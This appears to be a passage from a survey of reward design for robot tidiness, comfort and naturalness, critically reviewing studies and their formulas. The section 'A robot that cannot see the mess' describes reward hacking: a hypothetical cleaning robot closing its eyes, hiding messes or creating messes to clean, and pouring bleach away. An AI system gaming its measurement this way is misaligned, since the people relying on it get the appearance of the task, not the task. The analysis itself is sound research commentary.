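P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score, as long as the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

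For example, suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than the parked car. Most people would rank it lower than the parked car. The safe drive, the parked car, the unreliable car and the crash make six pairs. The reward orders five of them as most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

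In that example, the one disagreement is over whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash, but the coefficient counts it the same as any other pair, so a high score can hide a dangerous mistake. The score also depends on which behaviours the person sees. If none of the clips shows a robot leaning over a guest, the coefficient cannot show that the reward encourages it.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task. Participants chose between two ready-made rewards, sometimes with the coefficient and sometimes without it. They picked the reward that trained better learners 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. Their average rating of mental workload was also lower with the coefficient, falling from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Without it, more than half did no better than chance, which supports the finding that experienced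 people struggle to predict behaviour from a formula.

However, the test favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking behind it came from the task's true score, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better, so participants who trusted the coefficient were almost being told the answer.

Participants in a second study had less of this help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. All 11 could see whether their weights gave the marked landing a higher return, but only six also saw the coefficient. Learners trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other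 five.

The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the results varied widely. The average and standard error reported for the group of five are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. One more success in that group would have doubled its average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers also supplied the eight measurements, which they assumed were sufficient for the task. For comfort or naturalness, an engineer would first have to decide what to measure.

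### When a good description is not enough

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested whether a careful description of the goal would make all this tuning unnecessary. They asked a language model to write rewards for three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and gave it a detailed description that another model had written while looking at the true formula. They then used the alignment coefficient to compare each new reward with the true one.

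In the traffic simulation, the new reward agreed perfectly with the true one (1.00) when the goal was a high average speed, but agreement fell to 0.17 when the goal was to balance speed against safe distances. In the diabetes simulation, agreement was 0.84 for a reward that prioritized the cost of treatment and the risk of death, but 0.21 for one that prioritized the patient's health risks. Even an unusually precise verbal description may not specify how much of one thing is worth giving up for another.

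The researchers propose getting the weights from comparisons instead, without running the robot or a simulation. Language models first choose a few quantities to measure. The method then generates pairs of outcomes described by those quantities, such as one with few critical infections under a long, strict lockdown and one with more infections under looser rules. Someone chooses the better outcome in each pair, and the method fits the weights to those choices. When a language model made the choices using the same detailed description, agreement on the health-first diabetes reward rose from 0.21 to 0.84. On the traffic reward that balanced speed and distance, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

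No people made comparisons in these tests, and some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible. Roijers and colleagues' objection to hypothetical trade-offs also applies, because a person comparing the outcomes would see numbers instead of the behaviour.

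## Tidiness: what people judge and what formulas measure

Of the three qualities, tidiness ought to be the easiest to put into a formula. A camera above a table can supply the position and angle of everything on it, and nobody has to guess how a guest feels. Suppose an engineer starts with six pencils scattered over a desk and scores each layout by

score = −(sum of the distances between every two pencils)

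A heap scores highest under this formula. So the engineer subtracts points for any gap under two centimetres and for every degree a pencil is out of line with the edge of the desk, after which a neat row scores highest.

If the desk holds one of the pencils along with a fork, a toothbrush, a notebook and a plate, a row of pencil, fork and toothbrush scores well because long thin objects fit closely side by side. The row is straight and evenly spaced, but few people would call the desk tidy. The engineer could instead reward closeness only when objects belong to the same category, but would then have to choose the categories. *Tidy Up the Table* (Xu and Hsu, 2023) points out that a pencil belongs beside a notebook if we group things by use, but beside a fork if we want similar shapes to line up. Giving more weight to use puts the pencil beside the notebook, but it might also move the butter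 knife away from the other knives and next to the butter, which makes sense during a meal but not in a drawer.

### A published formula and 47 judges

*TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a full tidiness formula for tabletops, a weighted average of six components. The program generates many layouts, corrects collisions, and uses the formula to pick the tidiest. The researchers fixed the weights before asking 47 people to rank layouts by tidiness. The same people also rated ten other pairs of layouts on each component.

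| Component | Weight | How often people and formula agreed on the better layout of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 0.30 | 67% |
| Alignment | 0.20 | 88% |
| Centering | 0.20 | 50% |
| Orientation | 0.15 | 83% |
| Clearance | 0.15 | 63% |
| Group organization | 0.10 | 86% |

In the overall rankings, the formula's ordering of two layouts matched people's 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the rank correlation was 0.55. The formula measures part of what people judge as tidiness, but its weights look badly chosen. Compactness, centering and clearance matched human ratings least, yet they make up well over half the total weight. Grouping matched human ratings well but has the smallest weight. Ten pairs of layouts are too few to set better weights, but they suggest that the engineers and the people they asked differed on what matters for tidiness.

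The test of the formula was also easy, because the layouts came from a generator that had learned from sensible examples and most were already plausible. If a robot searched freely for the highest score, it might find layouts on which people and the formula agree much less often. The comparison with other programs also provides little evidence about human opinion, because Qian and colleagues used the same formula to select their training examples and to grade the results. It does show that avoiding collisions is not enough. On general tabletops, an earlier program called SceneScore produced more layouts without collisions or overhanging objects (95% against 89%), but its examples in Qian and colleagues' paper are poorly grouped.

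### Learning neatness from random moves

Xu and Hsu first surveyed people about what makes a table tidy. Over 90% of participants put grouping by type and function first, followed by visual neatness. Xu and Hsu therefore used separate programs for grouping and neatness. GPT-4, a language model, groups the objects and gives instructions such as placing one object near another, without exact positions. For each instruction, the system tries several free positions, and a neural network picks the one that produces the tidiest-looking image.

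To train the network, Xu and Hsu started from tidy layouts and repeatedly moved a random object to a random place. They assumed that each random walk made the table messier, and trained the network to score earlier images above later ones. This is preference learning with the order of the images in place of a person's choices, so people had to supply only the tidy starting layouts. Xu and Hsu noticed that a single random move can spoil a tidy table, while a messy one takes several more moves to look any worse. So they took more comparisons from the early steps and left wider gaps between the later images they compared.

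Thirty people judged the results on 70 simulated tables with objects from the training set. The full method averaged over 90% approval for both grouping and visual neatness. When GPT-4 chose the exact positions itself, neither figure exceeded 32%. When it chose only the groups and a collision check supplied the positions, people approved the grouping in 78.2% of judgements but the visual neatness in only 30.1%. Newer language models may place objects better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the gap between 30.1% and over 90% still shows how much the image score added. In a further 30 tests with unfamiliar objects, GPT-4 on its own sometimes lined up objects of similar size regardless of their use, much as the pencil formula does.

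The full method also got higher marks for grouping than the version with a collision check, although both used the same grouping instructions. Xu and Hsu explain that careless placement makes sensible groups hard to see. A formula that scores grouping and neatness separately and adds the results would miss this effect.

### Steps away from a template

Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, trained a tidiness score on a much larger collection of 224,225 scenes. They first made 413 templates by hand, each a set of spatial relations such as "fork left of the plate, knife right of it". The templates covered coffee tables, dining tables, office desks and bathrooms. A program turned each template into many tidy scenes by varying the objects and distances, then scattered the objects one at a time. Played backwards, each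 sequence runs from a messy table to a tidy one, and scene t in a sequence of T scenes receives the label

tidiness = (t − 1)/(T − 1)

With five scenes, the labels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A neural network learned to predict the label from an image, and a planner searched for moves that would raise the prediction.

The score is learned, but its label is a handcrafted proxy that counts random moves away from a template. Moving a fork lowers the label by 0.25, whether it moves a few centimetres or to the far end of the table. Every move lowers the label by the same amount, even though Xu and Hsu found that the first one often causes most of the loss in tidiness. A random move can even turn one tidy layout into another. If the knife landed beside the fork on the left of the plate, the layout would match another template, but the label would still fall to 0.75. Averaging over thousands of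 scenes should smooth out these rare accidents, but it cannot correct the assumption that all moves are equal.

The planner succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials and 85% of trials with a real robot arm (17 out of 20). However, success mainly meant reaching a score of 0.85 on the same network that had guided the planner. Kee and colleagues chose this threshold using the judgments of 17 people, who picked out the scenes they considered tidy from tidying sequences. The lowest score among those scenes averaged 0.849. For dining tables the average was 0.902, so a dining table that scores 0.86 counts as a success even though a typical participant would have wanted it tidier. The researchers suggest that people expect cutlery to lie where they will use it, and they acknowledge that their score often doesn't reflect what objects are for.

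In a more independent test, the 17 participants rearranged finished simulated tables until they were satisfied. They moved objects a total of 57 centimetres per table after the new method, compared with 65 and 88 centimetres after two earlier ones. But they rotated objects more, by 158 degrees compared with 102 and 150. When the new method was trained only to tell finished layouts from unfinished ones, participants moved objects 60 centimetres and found the work no more demanding. This suggests that the intermediate labels made little noticeable difference. The test included no tables arranged by another person for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the 57 centimetres was due to error and how much to taste.

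Taste seems to be part of the explanation. The 17 participants' ratings of individual scenes rose with the tidiness score, but they also varied more at higher scores. Participants largely agreed about messy tables but agreed less about which orderly tables were tidy.

### A robot that cannot see the mess

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. It could earn full reward by closing its eyes, or by covering messes with something it cannot see through. If it were rewarded for each mess it cleaned up, it could make new messes to clean. Unlike the robot that counts cleaned rooms in the theory of unhackable proxies, this one interferes with its own measurement. The paper notes that capping the reward would not help, because the robot can already earn full reward with its eyes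 closed.

In another of their hypothetical cases, a designer notices that a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so the designer measures its work by how much bleach it uses. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

The first problem could arise to some extent with tidiness scores that rely on camera images. Xu and Hsu write that their score, which uses a view from above, can favour stacking because it favours layouts in which objects "disappear" from the image. Stacked tuna cans are tidy, but a can hidden under an upturned bowl would also disappear from the image. Neither they nor Kee and colleagues report a robot hiding things, and both teams added rules outside the score that limit what the robot can do. In Xu and Hsu's system, the language model decides which object goes near which, and Kee and colleagues count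 any trial in which an object leaves the work area as a failure.

### How much people disagree

All the scores so far assume one standard of tidiness for everyone. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They compared the arrangements of each pair of people using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of placements two people share by the total number of distinct placements they made. The average was 0.27, which for ten objects means that two people put only about four in the same place. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because stoves and sinks leave less choice about where things go.

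*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, also found limited agreement. Its 372 annotators said where 268 kinds of object belong in a tidy house, and each combination of object and room received ten sets of answers. Even after the researchers kept only the eight sets that agreed best, about 90% of the data showed only "fair to moderate" agreement on a standard scale. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, medicines and packaged food. A simulated robot that placed every object where the majority chose satisfied only about 65% of the annotators per placement, on average.

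Benchmarks can hide this disagreement. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) combines the *Housekeep* answers into one imaginary user, who prefers whichever kind of place annotators accepted most often. It then marks as wrong other places that annotators had accepted.

People may be satisfied with arrangements they wouldn't choose themselves. Someone who keeps mugs in a cupboard, for example, may not mind finding them by the kettle. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, therefore asked people to rate arrangements as well as make them. They collected layouts from 75 people, trained a network on 67 people's layouts, and had the other eight people rate its predictions from 0 to 10. In one task, people sorted coloured shapes into two lines, some by colour and others by shape. Layouts copied from a random person scored 5.9 on average,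 while those the network tailored to the rater scored 9.7.

That task forces people to disagree. On a dining table, a generic tidy layout scored 7.0 on average and a personalised one scored 9.1. On an office desk, the scores were 7.8 and 8.9. With only eight raters these averages are uncertain, but they suggest that a shared standard can produce a fairly tidy table and that personal preference accounts for much of the remaining gap. Some of that preference is practical, since left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters when Kapelyukh and Johns plotted what the network had learned from the dining tables.

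### Whose categories, whose weights

The right categories also depend on the person. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) includes 96 scenarios in which an imaginary user gives a few examples of where things go. Most of these users sort by general category, such as clothes or toys, but some sort by material or by function, such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes. A program then has to place new objects in the same way.

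One program used WordNet, a handcrafted dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories, to put each new object with the most similar example. It was right 67.5% of the time overall, but only about 60% of the time in scenarios that involved sorting by function or by attributes such as material. A version of GPT-3 that first summarised the user's examples as a rule was right 91.2% of the time. Without the examples, the same model made sensible choices but matched the user's only 45.6% of the time. Current language models reason far better, but even a perfect reasoner would need some evidence of which drawer a particular person uses for socks. Wu and colleagues deliberately varied their scenarios, so the results do not show how much real households differ.

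An engineer could instead keep one formula and give each person their own weights. Fashae and colleagues tried this with four criteria: how well an object fits the space, how easily people can reach the things they use often, whether related objects are together, and whether an object is where most people would expect it. They took the weights from a questionnaire. For four participants chosen to represent different weightings, the resulting plans put 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of objects where the person had put them. The 40% result was for someone who weighted all four criteria equally. Four people are too few to show how well this works in general. The formula also relied partly on data, because the researchers estimated the preferred positions from participants' earlier arrangements. They allowed the planner to place each object only once, so that it could not collect reward by placing the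 same object repeatedly.

Participants in that study rated fit and convenience above grouping, whereas nearly everyone in Xu and Hsu's survey put grouping first. The tasks may explain the difference. On a bare table, grouping is one of the few ways to create order, while a kitchen's drawers, shelves and stove already suggest where things go. If so, an engineer could not safely reuse one task's weights for the other, even for the same person. Some participants also told Fashae and colleagues about considerations outside the four criteria, including looks and the needs of other people.

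*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026), a study of how robots should look for things at home, found that people preferred personalised predictions mainly for objects that move around the house. For objects with a widely shared place, a simple count of where people usually keep them remained a strong alternative. A fixed rule may therefore work for a frying pan but not for a phone charger.

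A robot also has to determine when not to put something away. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) treats this as a separate decision that depends on the user's preferences. A half-finished jigsaw puzzle would score poorly on compactness, alignment and clearance, but its owner would want the robot to leave every piece where it is.

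## Comfort: distance, jerk and force compared with human ratings

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. No sensor can measure those feelings directly, so engineers have to measure something that tends to cause them. They usually measure distance for robots that move among people, acceleration and jerk for vehicles, and position and force for robots that feed or touch someone.

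### A penalty for coming too close

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into an intimate zone (up to 0.45 metres), a personal zone (up to 1.2 metres), a social zone (up to 3.6 metres) and public space beyond. Many rewards for robots in crowds reduce these zones to a single threshold. *SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator for training such robots, gives the version that several well-known systems use. Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, Δt is the length of a time step, and α and β are weights.

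| Situation | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| The robot collides with something | −1 |
| The nearest person is less than 0.6 metres away | α × (d − 0.6) × Δt |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | β × (metres gained towards the goal) |

At half a metre from someone, the robot loses 0.1αΔt per step, and at 0.3 metres it loses three times as much.

Kapoor and colleagues object that the 0.6-metre threshold is arbitrary and that the formula leaves out speed, facing direction and what people are doing. A robot that comes up behind someone gets the same penalty as one that approaches from the front, although studies of personal space have found that the two disturb people differently. If two people are talking two metres apart, a robot that drives midway between them passes a metre from each and gets no penalty.

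Leaving out speed also gives the robot the same incentive to hurry past people as the table-setting reward did. At twice the speed, it spends half as long within 0.6 metres of someone and receives half the penalty. Francis and colleagues warn more generally that a score for each step makes a good reward only if the total reflects how the whole task went, and they say it usually doesn't.

### Training on people's opinions

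Kapoor and colleagues replaced the distance penalty with a neural network's estimate of discomfort. The network was trained on people's opinions about robots in rooms, and its score runs from 0 (extreme disturbance) to 1 (no disturbance). They trained a simulated robot on each reward in three rooms, each ten metres square. The easy room held one moving person. The middle one held seven people, mostly in groups, and a laptop that one of them sometimes used. In the hardest room, groups also formed and broke up while the robot was moving.

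| Room | Reward | Learned discomfort (0 is best) | Steps more than 0.45 m from everyone | Runs with a collision | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Handcrafted | −5.5 | 97.9% | 9% | 10% |
| Easy | Learned | −2.4 | 99.6% | 6% | 26% |
| Middle | Handcrafted | −17.8 | 99.7% | 2% | 50% |
| Middle | Learned | −4.6 | 97.3% | 12% | 8% |
| Hardest | Handcrafted | −22.4 | 99.8% | 13% | 53% |
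| Hardest | Learned | −5.4 | 98.9% | 1% | 4% |

In the hardest room, the robot trained on the learned score caused much less discomfort, as measured by that score, and nearly always finished in time. The other robot stayed out of people's personal space slightly more often, but it stood still for about half of an average run.

This is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks. The discomfort score was part of the second robot's training reward, and no one rated either robot. The scores also appear to be totals for a whole run, and the first robot's runs averaged 162 steps while the second's averaged 67. Per step, the scores are about −0.14 and −0.08, which reduces a fourfold difference to less than twofold. In the middle room, the second robot had the better discomfort score even though it hit a person in 6% of runs and the first robot never did.

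The first robot also did worse on its own distance penalty in the hardest room, with −1.0 against −0.34. It collided more often and reached the goal less often, so the second robot would probably have scored higher even under the handcrafted reward. Training had failed to find a good policy for that reward, possibly because the distance penalty replaces the progress reward whenever someone is within 0.6 metres, so the robot gets no credit there for heading towards its goal. In the learned version, the robot receives both. Kapoor and colleagues' results therefore cannot separate the effect of better information about comfort from the effect of a reward that is easier to learn from.

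### Eleven measurements and 70 raters

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, directly compared measurements of a robot's behaviour with people's opinions of it. They sent a small wheeled robot through eight situations in a laboratory, such as passing someone in a corridor or turning a blind corner. They ran each situation three times with different control settings, for 24 runs in all. For each run they computed 11 measurements, including the run's duration, the robot's speed, its distance from the nearest person and the share of time it spent in each of Hall's zones. The most elaborate measurement, "social work", adds up the forces with which the people and the robot would repel each other in a standard model of crowds. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated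 other people's movements.

The researchers sorted the runs into two groups twice, once by their measurements and once by their ratings. They compared the two sortings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups are identical and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. With all 11 measurements, the index was −0.04. The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the measurements. The highest index was 0.54, for the combination of speed, social work per second, time in the intimate zone, time in the personal zone and distance from the nearest person.

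The 0.54 is probably too high. The researchers chose the combination using the same 24 runs on which they scored it, and some of the 2,047 possible combinations will fit well by luck. Only new runs could show how much of the agreement is real. The −0.04 may be too low, because the researchers rescaled each measurement within each situation, giving the best of the three runs a 1, but left the ratings on one common scale. If people disliked all three runs at the blind corner, the ratings would all be low, but the best run on each measurement would still get a 1.

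Testing each measurement separately avoids searching through combinations. Distance from the nearest person, time in the intimate and social zones, speed, and time to reach the goal were among the measurements most closely related to the ratings. The distance measurements were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and anticipation, while speed was related only to anticipation. Smoothness was the hardest rating to capture. The researchers had expected the total amount of turning to reflect it, but only time to reach the goal did. The social work measurement was related to none of the four ratings.

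So an engineer who rewards distance is measuring something people respond to. But the survey did not ask about comfort by name, and Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that watching an animation lacks the psychological effect of sharing a room with the robot.

### People in the room

A year later, in *RESONATE*, much the same group (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) had 30 people walk around the same model of robot and rate its behaviour in person over 320 runs. The researchers compared eight navigation programs, none trained by reinforcement learning. They had planned to include trained policies, but most that used social costs performed poorly in the real world, and one popular policy ran too slowly on the robot's computer.

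The researchers compared distance with perceived safety in two of the eight situations, and in both, the programs that kept further away felt safer. But people wanted more than to feel safe. When two people crossed the robot's path from the same side, the program that kept the greatest distance, 1.2 metres on average, hesitated repeatedly. It received the highest rating for safety (4.1 out of 5) and the lowest for naturalness (1.3).

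At the blind corner, the same program kept an average of 0.83 metres from people and got an overall rating of 2.4. Another program averaged 0.50 metres and got 3.9, and its safety rating was higher too. The first program tended to stop in the middle of the turn just as someone appeared, and it reached the goal in only one run out of five. A reward whose only comfort term was distance would score the first program above the second, the reverse of the human ratings.

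With five runs for each program in each situation, most of these differences could be chance. Among the ratings, only the cautious program's low score for naturalness at the blind corner remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The participants were mostly young men with some experience of robots.

People adapt to a robot as they gain experience with it. Francis and colleagues report that several robots collided with visitors after a good record around their developers, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. An engineer who tunes a comfort penalty by watching the robot move among coworkers could likewise mistake their adaptation for good behavior by the robot. The right distance also depends on the robot's job. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should keep further from people than a guide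 robot, and that a hospital robot rushing a drug to an emergency can be less polite.

### A smoother formula for personal space

Some of these faults come from a crude formula, and engineers can write better ones. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, built a reward from all four of Hall's zones. They surround each person with a cost that is highest at the body and fades gradually, with no sudden edge at 0.6 metres. The costs of neighbouring people add up, so the gap between two people standing together costs more than the space beside one of them. The robot's own cost, C, is a weighted average over everything within five metres of it, and the comfort reward at each step is

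r = −15 × (C now − C one step earlier)

The robot loses reward as it moves into a crowd and gains reward as it moves out.

The researchers tested this with two learning programs in simulated crowds of 15 people. In one test, where everyone crossed a circle, the first program's robot spent 3.8% of its time within 25 centimetres of someone when it had no comfort term. An older distance penalty reduced this to 2.4%, a penalty on closing speed to 2.0%, and the new formula to 1.4%. With the new formula, the robot also moved more smoothly and reached its goal in 87% of runs instead of 83%, though its path was about 7% longer. With the second program, the older distance penalty led to more collisions than no comfort term (16% against 11%), while the new formula led to slightly fewer (10%).

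It is less clear that the new formula describes comfort. It rewards changes in cost, which is very close to potential-based shaping, so it may hardly alter which behaviour is best. Without discounting, a robot that squeezes past a person halfway along its route would receive no net penalty. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the net effect is a penalty of 0.15 × C per step and another for finishing the run in a crowd. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better guidance during training, and a learner strong enough to find the best policy might go back to squeezing past people.

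Soualhi and colleagues also tried a version that accounted for the direction in which each person was walking, which is part of what Kapoor and colleagues found missing from the older reward. It did worse. With the first program, time within 25 centimetres of someone rose from 1.4% to 4.1%, and the robot still intruded about as often from the front as from behind. The researchers suggest that the penalties are hard to learn from because they change direction whenever someone turns. If they are right, a reward that describes comfort more accurately can produce worse behaviour because it is harder to learn from.

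The weight of 15 is also a compromise. Larger weights kept the robot further from people, but very large ones made it so cautious that it reached its goal less often. Even with the new formula, the robots collided with someone in at least a fifth of corridor runs, and the comfort figures leave those runs out because they cover only successful ones. All of these figures come from the simulator. The researchers plan to ask people for their preferences and to try the policies on a real robot.

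### Acceleration and jerk in vehicles

Passengers in a car feel its changes of motion, so comfort terms for driving usually penalise acceleration, jerk or sharp steering. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard definition of comfort suitable for a reward function. The main industry standard measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height and the length of the ride. Six of the works they reviewed penalised strong acceleration or braking, and three penalised jerk. Two penalised hard braking specifically, which could discourage an emergency stop. Nine had no comfort term, which would count as a missing attribute in Knox and colleagues' audit of driving rewards.

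*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives comfort the lowest priority in its reward, below safety and progress. This order settles how much comfort counts relative to the other two, but not how to measure it.

The evidence for using jerk to measure comfort is mixed. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, call the earlier research inconclusive. A 1976 survey of public transport concluded that passengers were unlikely to accept jerk above 2.94 m/s³. A study on Swedish trains found that half of passengers were uncomfortable at a sideways jerk of only 0.6 m/s³, but its thresholds depended on how the researchers filtered the measurements. The 2.94 limit is still in use, and *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Autonomous Driving Based on Cooperative Vehicle Infrastructure System* gives it as the recommended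 limit in a driving reward.

De Winkel and colleagues then seated 23 people in a moving driving simulator with their eyes closed and gave each person 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. After each push, the participants gave a number for how uncomfortable it was. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration, as the researchers expected, but the participants found pushes with higher jerk more comfortable.

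The likely reason is that a push with the same peak acceleration and more jerk ends sooner. For the smooth pushes in the experiment, doubling the jerk halves the duration and cuts the distance moved to a quarter, so participants may have been reacting to a smaller movement. The experiment shows that jerk on its own is a poor measure of discomfort, since its effect depends on how long the motion lasts and how strong the acceleration is. It does not show that passengers like abrupt braking, because a car stopping at a red light has to lose all its speed, so the movement cannot be made smaller in the same way.

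This has not stopped engineers from citing the study in support of jerk penalties. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, credit it with finding a strong correlation between jerk and ride quality, and then penalise jerk. Their printed formula, before weighting, is

jerk penalty = −(|jerk| / 150)^(1/4)

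for each step of 0.04 seconds. Because of the exponent, small jerks cost nearly as much as large ones. Suppose the car has to increase its acceleration by 0.6 metres per second squared. If it does so in one step, the jerk is 15 and the penalty is 0.56. If it spreads the change evenly over ten steps, the jerk is only 1.5, but the penalty is 0.32 for each step and 3.2 in total. The abrupt change costs less than a fifth as much as the gentle one. With the square of jerk in place of the fourth root, the gentle change would cost a tenth as much as the abrupt one.

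This is the same mistake as in the table-setting reward's comfort term, but it did not ruin the result here. Kumar and colleagues report that their trained cars drove with less jerk than the human drivers in their data, perhaps because a separate penalty on acceleration and the reward for keeping a suitable gap also favoured steady driving. They compared recordings of motion, so it is unknown whether passengers would have noticed the difference.

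### Feeding someone with a fork

A robot that gives physical care has to come closer to a person than any personal-space penalty would allow. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) presents a comfort formula for a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. The arm's movements are planned by search instead of reinforcement learning, but the planner depends on its handcrafted formula just as a reinforcement learner depends on its reward function.

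They first asked people with limited mobility what mattered. One answered that the arm should stay low so as not to block the view, and should also be fast. The researchers turned the first part of this into an imaginary cone that starts at the mouth and widens outwards. Food, fork and arm cost nothing on the line straight out from the mouth, and the cost rises as they stray from it:

cost = 1 − exp(−k × (offset / distance from the mouth)²)

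The exponent for a given offset is four times as large at ten centimetres from the mouth as at twenty, so the arm has to approach more precisely as it gets closer. The value of k is larger above the mouth than below it, which keeps the arm out of the person's line of sight.

A second formula measured efficiency by how much of the food would remain outside the mouth after a bite. Efficiency and comfort often conflict. If a long carrot lies across the fork, the most comfortable approach may bring only its tip within reach, while the approach that allows a proper bite brings the arm close to the face.

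In a small study with a real robot, people significantly preferred movements that balanced the two formulas to movements that minimised the comfort cost alone. Only the balanced movements did significantly better than a fixed fork position. Even if the arm stays within its cone, a diner who has to bite repeatedly at the tip of a carrot is presumably not very comfortable. The comfort formula worked as one part of a broader description of a good bite, but worked poorly when the planner optimised nothing else.

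The cone also covers only the approach to the mouth. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) points out that it leaves out what happens once the fork is inside, where force matters more than distance. The researchers tested a robot that adjusts its stiffness in response to force with 11 people and eight kinds of food. When the robot feeds someone a strawberry, the fork should give way easily as it enters the mouth, hold firm during the bite, and stay firm in the direction of exit so that the person can pull the strawberry off.

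A penalty on contact force, like the one in the table-setting reward, would apply equally to all three moments. A penalty strong enough to make the fork enter gently would also discourage the robot from holding the fork steady while the person bites. A much weaker one might allow the excessive force of the scratching robot. An engineer could write a separate penalty for each stage of the bite, but the robot would then have to recognise when each stage ends, and people differ in how they bite.

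## Naturalness: gait rewards, motion data and human ratings

Naturalness concerns how a movement looks, and most research on it involves robots that walk. Their basic task is easy to measure, because a simulator tracks the robot's exact speed. But many ways of moving the legs produce the same speed, and only a few look like walking.

### What a reward for speed leaves out

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated robot dog with a reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The robot followed the commands accurately, moving at 0.82 metres per second when the command was 0.8, but it did this by vibrating its legs and striking the ground hard with its feet. The researchers considered the policy too violent to try on a real robot.

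The reward had no term for effort or impact, so a violent movement scored as well as a gentle one at the same speed. The policy also exploited errors in the simulated contact between foot and ground, so the same vibration might not have moved a real robot.

To prevent such gaits, engineers add style terms, which describe how the robot should move. These are some common ones.

| Style term | What it measures | What it discourages |
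|---|---|---|
| Energy | Motor torque times joint speed, added up over the joints | Vibrating and flailing |
| Smooth action | Change in the motor commands from one step to the next | Jitter |
| Foot clearance | Height of each foot as it swings forward | Shuffling and tripping |
| Long footsteps | Time each foot spends in the air | Rapid tapping |
| Symmetry | Difference between what the left and right legs do | Limping |
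| Level body | Tilt and vertical speed of the trunk | Lurching |
| Contact force | Force on the feet above a limit | Stamping |

The handcrafted reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison has 13 style terms and two terms for speed and turning. Its weights range from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for bending a joint past its limit. Most of the style terms penalise a specific fault that appears when the reward is too simple, so a robot could avoid all of these faults and still look odd.

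Some style terms also rule out movements that are natural in other situations. A penalty on tilting keeps a robot steady on a flat floor, but a dog leans into a slope. In *PALO*, a study of posture control in robot dogs, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that such penalties make robots more stable but less agile.

### Smoothness formulas and people's choices

If people judged naturalness mainly by smoothness, a formula for jerk would predict their choices well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, tested this on computer-generated animations of people. Annotators saw four versions of the same action and picked the most natural one. The researchers turned the answers into pairs and checked how often each formula ranked the chosen version higher, which guessing would do half the time.

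| Measure | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Feet passing through the floor | 54% |
| Acceleration | 64% |
| Jerk | 65% |
| Contact between body and ground | 72% |
| Neural network trained on people's choices | 85% |

The network still agreed with people 81% of the time on animations from a different program, so it had learned more than the quirks of the first program. Each formula in the table was tested on its own, and a weighted sum of several might do better. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down all the rules, and point out that a formula for foot contact would miss an impossibly twisted arm.

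All ten annotators gave the same answer to 82% of the 312 questions used to test agreement. This suggests that people share a sense of what natural movement looks like, although the annotators had training, passed a test and followed written instructions to reject jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs.

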